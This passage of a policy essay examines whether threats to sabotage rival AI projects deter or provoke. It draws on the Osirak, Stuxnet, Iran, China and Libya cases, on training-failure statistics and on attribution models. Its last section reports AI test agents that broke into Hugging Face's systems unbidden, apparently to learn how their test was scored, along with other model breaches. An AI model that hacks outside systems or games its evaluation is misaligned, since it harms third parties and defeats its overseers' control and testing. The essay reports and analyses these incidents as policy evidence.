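The reader who arrived at 60 per cent also described a response between restraint and war. American hawks would find it easier to argue for more hacking of Chinese projects than for a wider conflict, so retaliation could take the form of sabotage. Each side would keep damaging the other's AI work without stopping its own. The reader expected this to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. After that, either cheaper training would let states build it in secret, or better security would keep saboteurs out and let China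 speed up its project.

That forecast fits neither camp's view, because the threat would neither stop the target nor start a war. It is still a guess, and the closest real cases are nuclear programmes that continued after a rival threatened or sabotaged them.

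## What threatened and sabotaged nuclear programmes did next

Governments have attacked one another's nuclear sites since 1942, and have planned or threatened many other attacks without carrying them out. These cases are the closest evidence available on how a target interprets a sabotage threat and whether it responds with restraint, speed, secrecy or a first strike.

### Iraq after Osirak

In the late 1970s France was building Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, for Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel tried to stop the project with diplomacy, a media campaign, sabotage and assassination, all of which failed. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating.

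Saddam Hussein concluded that Iraq needed a deterrent. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, recounts how Saddam put Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, back to work, telling him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". The programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those totals may be unreliable, because much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former Iraqi scientists who disagree with one another. Reiter notes that several people have accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating or lying.

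Iraq also hid the work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could confirm that Osirak was gone while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some of these sites escaped American bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States did not know about them.

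Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack had mixed effects. It set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb. Saddam had wanted one before the attack, and in 1975 he publicly called the reactor purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. But Braut-Hegghammer found that the effort before the attack was "directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife).

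Defenders of the attack on Osirak say it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter sets out and disputes, argued that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because it had lost the reactor and had to enrich uranium instead. The length of the delay depends on how fast Osirak could have made plutonium, and estimates differ widely. The most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq might have needed more.

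| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **CIA** | 1 kg | 5 years |
| **Iraqi programme** | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| **French** | 4 kg | 15 months |
| **Israelis** | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| **Tamsett** | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

All these timelines assume that nobody would have noticed. Reiter thinks this very unlikely, because Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and would have used far more fuel than research required. France could then have stopped supplying the fuel. Jafar expected the uranium route, which nobody was inspecting, to produce enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

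Reiter's argument about the reactor is persuasive, but he also thinks that technical problems would have kept Iraq from building a bomb by 1991 with or without the attack. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed did stop Iraq. The attack's effect on Saddam's effort is therefore easier to establish than its effect on his timetable. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a 1983 CIA assessment, judged the attack a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

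Saddam reacted as the spiral model predicts, though he was hardly a security-seeker, having invaded Iran nine months before the raid. He fits Glaser's missing type, the state that is both greedy and insecure. He may also have expected the attack. In October 1981 he explained why Iraq had seen it coming, according to a summary of a recorded meeting in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors* (1981). If he did expect it, he found the danger credible and went ahead with the programme anyway, but this was easy to claim after the raid.

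### Israel's standing threat, and Syria

After the raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that his country would not let its enemies develop weapons of mass destruction. This "Begin Doctrine" is probably the closest historical parallel to MAIM, since it openly threatened to attack weapons programmes rather than to retaliate for an attack.

Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help and concealed it from the IAEA. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not publicly known to have tried to rebuild.

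Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 one, defends both in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*. He argues that they delayed the two programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. Syria did not retaliate, he says, because Israel did not claim responsibility, which gave President Bashar al-Assad "room for denial" and spared him the need to respond. But Assad could not rely on denial if he wanted to rebuild, because Israel had shown that it could find the site. He also depended on a foreign supplier, and from 2011 he was fighting a civil war, which Yadlin counts among the reasons that the programme was not revived.

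Syria is good evidence that an early attack on a single site can end a programme, but poor evidence for deterrence, because Israel's declared policy had led Assad to hide his reactor rather than give it up. The calm that followed also depended on Israel's silence, which made it easier for Assad to avoid retaliating. A government that has announced which projects it will sabotage would find it harder to give its target that option. Yadlin himself doubts that the doctrine will always work, since Israel's enemies have learned to use centrifuges, which are easier to disperse and bury than a reactor.

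### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Natanz

Between about 2007 and 2010, malware later named Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Stuxnet changed their speed or pressure while showing the operators normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009.

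Iran's engineers did not know why their centrifuges were failing. The machines were an old and fragile design, and the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that Iran normally replaced up to 10 per cent of them each year. Several hundred failures would therefore not have seemed strange. American officials told David Sanger of the *New York Times* that the Iranians blamed bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, and dismissed some of their staff. When a few machines failed, the Iranians also shut down whole groups of 164 to search for sabotage.

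While Iran mistook the sabotage for accidents, it had no reason to retaliate, but also no reason to stop its nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to learn from rising sabotage how alarmed its rivals are. A state can't learn this from sabotage that passes for an accident, so a saboteur has to choose between hiding an attack and using it to send a message.

Security researchers exposed Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, and that November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had damaged some centrifuges. Iran kept installing centrifuges and had about 19,000 in place by late 2013. It also put more effort into hacking. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and for a campaign against American banks.

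Under an agreement in 2015, Iran accepted close inspection and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. Sanctions and a new president probably had more to do with this than Stuxnet did. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and a year later Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and most observers blamed Israel. Iran recognised the explosion as sabotage and responded two days later by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, close to the 90 per cent used in bombs.

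Threats alone had already affected where Iran built its nuclear plants. In 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA that it wanted a backup because other countries had threatened to attack Natanz. Western governments suspected that it had meant to make bomb material there in secret, and both explanations may be right.

### Iran after the bombing

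By 2023 Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within weeks, and some of its officials had hinted that it might. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iranian decisions between October 2023 and January 2025, finds that Iran's leaders came to fear that openly using the programme as a threat would invite an attack. They tried to calm relations abroad while quietly moving closer to a weapon, so the fear of attack restrained what they said and showed more than what they did.

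Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next scheduled round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The day before the Israeli attack, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were supposed to visit it the day the bombing began, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

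The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. That September, Iran agreed in Cairo to terms for new inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November. These dates come from the agency's report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

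The bombing badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Israel and the US strike Iran* judged that Iran was not enriching uranium, its main sites were wrecked or unusable, and dozens of its nuclear scientists and engineers were dead.

The attackers also know less than they did. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By 13 November 2026, they could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The inspectors also could not trace 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Nobody outside Iran can therefore rule out that it is building a weapon, though Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the missing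 information does not prove that it is.

Iran still denies wanting a bomb. But Mohsen Rezaei, its top security official, has said it will not send even a particle of its enriched uranium abroad, and Iran rejected a Russian proposal to take the uranium away. The government says it needs the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

Iranian officials now treat inspections as part of the danger. They have accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that both rounds of attacks followed IAEA findings. Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection* quotes Iran's mission as saying that normal inspections "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances". Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد* reports that Iran has also told the IAEA that it cannot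 even discuss inspections while the American president keeps openly threatening Iranian nuclear sites.

This would be a convenient excuse for a government hiding a bomb, but a government that believed compliance offered no protection would say the same thing. Iran has some grounds for that belief. The United States abandoned the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it, and Israel attacked when talks and an inspection were expected. An American promise to leave a compliant Iran alone would now be very hard to believe.

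### China in 1969

The Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might attack China's nuclear sites but never did, so any effect its threats had came without bombing. China had tested its first atomic bomb five years earlier and had a small arsenal. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and fighting along the border continued into the summer.

On 18 August 1969 an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Later that month Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out its allies about such a strike. Michael Gerson, in a 2010 study for the American research organisation CNA, argues that China's leaders began to take Soviet threats seriously only after this. They may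 have trusted the report more because it came from Washington.

Beijing had been resisting border talks, but on 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing's airport and agreed to reopen them. A week later Zhou proposed that both countries promise not to attack each other, including with nuclear weapons.

China's leaders agreed to talk but still suspected that the Soviet Union might use the negotiations as cover for a surprise attack, and in October most of them left Beijing. Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces on high alert and dispersed hundreds of thousands of troops. Soviet officers who detected this could have mistaken it for preparation to strike. The negotiators met on 20 October, and no attack came.

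Advocates of deterrence can fairly call the talks a success, and critics can point to the alert. But Moscow was asking China to stop skirmishing and start talking, which China could do with little sacrifice. China kept the nuclear programme that the Soviet Union had hinted at destroying, and in late September, at the height of the crisis, it tested a hydrogen bomb. The scare also helped to push Beijing towards the United States, which Moscow badly wanted to avoid.

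### Libya's bargain and North Korea's lesson

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and in October it and its allies had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Israeli intelligence had missed the nuclear programme altogether, according to the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*.

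The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear programme. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in "Who 'Won' Libya?" (2005), gave more weight to years of sanctions and secret diplomacy, and to Washington's willingness to settle for a change in Libya's policies rather than its regime. Conditions were nearly ideal for a threat to work. Gaddafi could believe that defiance was dangerous and that compliance was safe, and he was giving up little that worked, since much of his equipment was still in crates.

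In March 2011 Gaddafi's forces were closing in on rebels in eastern Libya, and NATO countries began air strikes to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. NATO did not intervene over Libya's former weapons programme, but that would hardly reassure another ruler considering a similar bargain. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the 2003 agreement "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". North Korean state media cited Iraq and Libya after a nuclear test in 2016. When American officials spoke in 2018 of a "Libya model" for North Korea, a North Korean vice foreign minister replied that the country had sacrificed a great deal to avoid Libya's fate.

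Libya's fate gave North Korea a reason, or at least an argument, for keeping its nuclear weapons. It cannot explain why North Korea wanted them in the first place, because North Korea first tested one in 2006, when Gaddafi was still in power and on good terms with the West.

North Korea had once limited its nuclear programme under threat. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor site, and William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that Washington had been ready to risk a war. North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The freeze lasted until the agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. If they were right, it had pursued enrichment out of inspectors' sight while freezing the plutonium work they could see.

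### What the statistics leave out

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states with a history of violent conflict with the target were more likely to consider an attack, especially if the target was authoritarian. Contrary to earlier arguments, fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

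Some of the cases in Fuhrmann's later chapter don't fit this last result well. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected condemnation. The United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean sites partly because of the likely military consequences. A pattern can hold across many cases even if the expected consequences of attacking were decisive in a few, but those few include several of the most dangerous targets.

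In a second study, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. They found that peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks did less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. But Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) acknowledge in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that there had been only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq and Syria. The peacetime finding therefore rests on two cases, one of which scholars still dispute.

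Neither study measures how targets interpreted a threat, or how often a threat made an attack unnecessary, which would be difficult to count. Suppose rivals threaten 20 programmes, and eight governments give up before outsiders learn of the programme. A historian would find 12 threats, all of them failures, although the true success rate was 40 per cent. Nicholas Miller similarly argued in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) that sanctions seem to fail because the states most afraid of them never start a weapons programme, which leaves the determined ones to be punished.

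Outsiders learned of one such retreat only through espionage. American intelligence agencies reported in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, though it kept developing enrichment. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's secret sites were exposed. Even with this information, they could not isolate the effect of the American army's presence in neighbouring Iraq.

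Selection also affects the record of attacks. Governments usually bomb a programme after threats and diplomacy have failed, so the states they bomb are already more stubborn than most. Some of the defiance seen after an attack may therefore predate it. This matters less for Iraq, where Braut-Hegghammer could compare the programme before and after the raid.

### From reactors to datacentres

Civilian use did not protect nuclear sites. Osirak was attacked even though it was officially a research reactor under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. Datacentres might likewise be attacked even if they also serve hospitals and banks. Dual use also makes compliance more expensive for an AI developer, because a state that restricted its AI research would lose revenue as well as military potential, whereas Libya gave up equipment that earned it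 nothing.

How far the target has already got may matter more. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that an attack may persuade a state with little nuclear technology that rebuilding is not worthwhile. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and may become more determined. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis. If it holds for AI, the United States and China resemble Iran much more than Syria. They have the engineers, the factories and many sites, and they can keep copies of a trained model in places that no saboteur knows about. China is a partial exception because it depends on foreign chipmaking equipment. France refused to rebuild Osirak after the raid, and a developer that relied on one foreign supplier could be refused replacements in the same way.

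A faster contest could favour the saboteur. Saddam's larger programme took a decade to reach the threshold of a bomb. If an intelligence recursion could decide the contest within a year or two, a six-month delay would matter far more than it did in the nuclear cases, and the target would have less time to build something bigger in secret. The target would also have less time to negotiate. China and the Soviet Union needed about two months to get from the first serious alarm to the opening of talks, even though both wanted to avoid war.

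These cases have no close parallel to the private ownership of AI laboratories. Saddam could free a physicist and multiply his budget by decree. An American president would have to deal with companies whose investors might prefer to move their datacentres, insure them or lobby for protection. If the government responded to a threat by taking over the laboratories and guarding them with soldiers, its programme would be safer from sabotage but would look much more like a bid for dominance.

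Nuclear powers have rarely suffered attacks of this kind. The Soviet Union held back from attacking China's programme in 1969, and the United States did not strike the Soviet programme in the 1950s, though some American officials wanted to. India and Pakistan both considered such attacks in the 1980s and later agreed not to make them. The one attack that Fuhrmann records on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. Israel did not retaliate. The finding that attackers disregard retaliation comes mostly from cases in which the target had no nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about missile strikes on American or Chinese datacentres. It may apply better to malware. The saboteurs of Natanz damaged about a thousand centrifuges before Iran knew it was under attack, and a nuclear arsenal would not have helped Iran find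 the attackers.

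## When a failed training run is taken for sabotage

While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, Iranian engineers blamed bad parts. A state that expects sabotage may make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for failures caused by bad parts. AI developers would have many chances to make this mistake, because large training runs often break down.

### How often training fails without an enemy

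Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, that work in step. The chips keep combining their results, so in the usual setup a single failure stops them all, and training restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Adding chips makes these failures more frequent. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

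The best-known figures come from Meta's report on Llama 3, a model it released in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of them. Automatic recovery still kept the run productive more than 90 per cent of the time.

Meta has since published figures for a job twice that size, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware again accounted for 78 per cent of them.

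| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory attached to the GPUs** | 155 | 22.9% |
| **Plug-in devices, including drives and GPUs** | 122 | 18.0% |
| **Faulty GPU calculation** | 50 | 7.4% |
| **Software bugs** | 48 | 7.1% |
| **Numerical errors and silent data corruption** | 37 | 5.5% |
| **Network switches and cables** | 36 | 5.3% |
| **Cooling** | 2 | 0.3% |
| **Unknown** | 7 | 1.0% |
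| **Everything else** | 221 | 32.6% |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster takes about ten minutes, which would leave less than half the time for training. They have designed a system that lets most of the cluster keep training while one part recovers, which reduces the time lost to failures but not how often they happen.

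Nobody would mistake most training failures for sabotage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three months of training at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company's monitoring system identified 38,236 failures with a clear sign, such as an error message. Engineers typically detected these in about a minute and found the source within 15 minutes. Another 5,948 failures had no clear sign. For example, a job might stop making progress without reporting an error, or slow down for no obvious reason.

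These failures are harder to explain because the same symptom can have different causes. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs crashed 62 times because a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Engineers' code caused 41 of these crashes, and the hardware or system software caused the other 21. The engineers also kept changing the code during training. When a job failed just after a change, Wan and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether the new code or the machines had caused the failure.

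The most puzzling failures come from silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. It caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Because the machines share their results, one machine's error can spread to all of them, making its source hard to find. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty GPUs.

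Meta traced its 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion suddenly rose by more than ten million. The cause was a faulty machine, but an investigator expecting sabotage could easily have taken such a precise change for tampering.

Some faults leave little to investigate. *Leto* (2026) notes that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that other faults come and go with temperature, workload or power fluctuations, and attributes much unstable training to the model's design, the data or the settings rather than to hardware.

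At one failure every 18 minutes, a developer with 100,000 GPUs would have 80 failures a day. If 1 per cent remained unexplained, as in Meta's smaller job, it would have an unexplained failure on most days. It would also have about four numerical failures a day, some of which might take days to trace.

### How a threat changes the meaning of an accident

Suppose, for illustration, that B runs such a cluster, that 1 per cent of its serious failures are sabotage, and that a suspicious pattern appears in 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 10 per cent of accidents. Out of 1,000 serious failures, ten would be sabotage, and eight of those would look suspicious. Of the 990 accidents, 99 would look suspicious. The chance that a suspicious failure is sabotage is therefore 8 in 107, or about 7 per cent, so B's engineers would be right to check their hardware first.

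Then A announces that it is ready to sabotage B's project, and B decides that 10 per cent of its serious failures are probably sabotage. Out of 1,000 serious failures, B now expects 170 to look suspicious, 80 of them sabotage and 90 accidents, so it puts the chance that any one of the 170 is sabotage at 47 per cent. The machines fail exactly as they did before, but B now has to take seriously the possibility that each suspicious failure is an attack.

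B's reasoning is sound, since a threat of sabotage is a good reason to expect more of it, but its new estimate may be wrong. If A was only trying to deter B and has sabotaged nothing new, the true rate is still 1 per cent. If B then retaliated after every suspicious failure, it would be punishing A for an accident 93 per cent of the time.

A proper investigation would help. Suppose that when a failure looks suspicious, B's engineers can trace it to a worn-out part in 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of sabotage cases. If they find such a part, the chance of sabotage drops from 47 to about 16 per cent. Meta's experience suggests that the investigation could take days, and B's leaders might not want to wait if they thought a second attack was coming. The engineers may also be biased, since someone whose mistake had ruined an expensive run would probably prefer the government to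 blame foreign saboteurs.

### Common knowledge and cover

In proposing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly. In the next paragraph, they point out that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives "cover" to many cyberattacks. They present this as an advantage, because attacks that leave few visible signs should cause less diplomatic trouble.

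State A could announce that it is ready to sabotage dangerous AI projects and then refuse to say which failures it caused. But common knowledge of A's readiness would help a rival state, B, understand an attack only if B could recognise it as one. If A's attacks look like accidents, B knows that A might be attacking but cannot tell when. B is then likely to suspect A of causing many failures that A had nothing to do with.

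The problem is worse if A also uses sabotage as a warning when talks fail, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. B could then mistake an accident for a warning. Suppose B had just agreed to stop short of A's red line, and a week later one of B's large training runs failed for no clear reason. B might conclude that A had moved the line or had never meant to respect it.

A could deny responsibility, but a state that relies on cover would do so whether or not it was guilty, so B would learn little from the denial. Even if A keeps its promise, unexplained accidents can therefore raise B's estimate of the chance that A will sabotage a project that has stopped (*q* in the earlier inequality).

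### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can deter without attribution. That is reasonable for B's decision to start a forbidden project, since B would lose the project whichever rival wrecked it. But attribution still affects what B does after a failure, and whether other states expect to be punished for sabotaging a project that has stopped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the second point in general terms: an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and AI could make some attacks much harder to trace.

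Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a formal model of this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Several possible attackers face one defender, who sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack has happened and who was behind it. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty attacker but pays a cost for punishing an innocent one. It can make three kinds of mistake, and each has a counterpart in AI, with B as the defender:

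- *False alarm.* B blames sabotage for a hardware fault.
- *Detection failure.* B blames a hardware fault for sabotage, as Iran did.
- *Misidentification.* B blames A for sabotage by another state.

The model's main result is that attackers can hide behind the one the defender suspects most. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less to fear from retaliation, so they become more aggressive too.

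A would make itself the chief suspect by announcing a sabotage threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B knows somebody has sabotaged its project and at first suspects A and a third state, C, equally. B retaliates against each with a probability equal to its suspicion of that state. If retaliation would do C 8 units of harm, C can expect to lose 4 by attacking, so it holds back if it would gain only 3. If A then announces its threat and B comes to think A four times as likely as C to be responsible, B's suspicion of C falls to 20 per cent. C's expected loss falls to 1.6, so C attacks.

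More sabotage does not necessarily strengthen MAIM. It would give B more to fear if it went past A's line, but C has not promised to spare B if B complies. C might want to cripple a compliant B for commercial reasons, or hope to set B and A against each other. Baliga and colleagues also find that others are more likely to imitate more aggressive attackers. They cite the American finding that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient scapegoat because it was already notorious for hacking.

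The model assumes that each attacker's gain doesn't depend on what the other attackers do, which fits AI badly. If A wrecks B's project, C benefits without taking any risk, so C might prefer to leave the sabotage to A. This incentive would weaken the effect, and could reverse it for states that only want B's project stopped. It would matter less for a state that wanted A and B to quarrel.

Better attribution does not always help either. Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, so developers have good reason to invest in diagnosing their own faults. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, as can insisting on too much certainty. They also find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less after an ambiguous attack. B might therefore benefit from announcing that it will not retaliate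 for failures it cannot explain, though this would give saboteurs more reason to disguise their work as an accident.

Suspicion can also lead investigators to blame the wrong state when an intrusion is real. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered hackers in its computers. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

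### The *Maine* and the Baltic cables

The United States had made a similar judgement a century earlier, after the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans sympathised with the rebels. In March, a US Navy court of inquiry decided that a mine had exploded under the ship and set off its ammunition, but could not determine who was responsible. A Spanish inquiry concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship, and investigators never agreed on which account was right. Many American newspapers and politicians blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within ten weeks of the explosion.

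In 1911, after army engineers had exposed the wreck, a second Navy board again blamed an explosion outside the hull. But in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (1976), Admiral Hyman Rickover argued that the probable cause was heat from a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. A 1998 computer study for *National Geographic* did not rule out either explanation.

The explosion of the USS Maine was not the only cause of the Spanish-American War, since the United States and Spain had been quarrelling over Cuba for years. But that quarrel made it easier for Americans to believe that a Spanish mine had sunk the ship, and each country's inquiry reached the conclusion that suited its own side. If B's training run failed during a confrontation with A, investigators on both sides would be under the same pressure, and they would have no physical wreck to recover and examine.

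Telling sabotage from accident has been almost as hard with the recent damage to cables under the Baltic Sea as with a failed training run, even though investigators had ships, anchors and crews to examine. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for nearly 60 miles and damaged five cables. Western officials suspected Russia, because the ship belonged to the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. But in January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that American and European intelligence services were coming to believe that inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships had caused the recent breaks by accident. Some Finnish politicians and former officials rejected this explanation.

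The courts have not settled the matter either. Prosecutors alleged negligence rather than intent. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor had dropped because its securing mechanism failed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025). The court also ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S* reports that an appeals court revived the case in August 2026.

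The appeals court accepted that the anchor had come loose by accident. But after the authorities contacted the ship, the crew allegedly gave false information about the anchors and let one drag for more than three hours. Dagens PS's *Rättegång efter kabelsabotage* quotes lawyers who say that, in the court's view, this changed the nature of the event. The officers deny any crime and now face a new trial.

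A second ship, the Fitburg, damaged two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025. On 5 November 2026 the District Court convicted its captain and boatswain of aggravated sabotage and sentenced both to prison, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*. The judges found that the anchor's lock worked and that somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. They concluded that both men knew it was dragging along the seabed. The men can still appeal.

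Even this verdict doesn't establish that Russia ordered the damage. The prosecutors did not claim to know who had lowered the anchor. The first finding of intent took ten months, even with drag marks on the seabed and a crew in custody. The two ships did much the same thing within about a year of each other, yet the court found a mechanical failure in one case and a deliberate act in the other. If both findings stand, a government that had assumed a common cause would have been wrong about at least one of them.

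### AI agents that broke in unbidden

The appeals court's distinction between how an event began and what people did next is useful for a new kind of incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

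The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The detailed public explanations came on 26 August.

There were other such cases. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press.

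If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese laboratory, China's investigators would have found hundreds of attackers working together from the systems of a leading American developer. Washington could not have explained the attack for the first week, because the company had no explanation. The truth, that software had attacked a foreign laboratory to learn how a test was marked, would have sounded like a poor excuse, and few officials in Beijing would have believed it if the United States had already announced that it was ready to sabotage dangerous Chinese projects.

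An American company would also have held much of the evidence. Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but only OpenAI had the full records of what its agents had been doing and why. A Chinese victim would have had to rely on OpenAI and on outside investigators who were also American.

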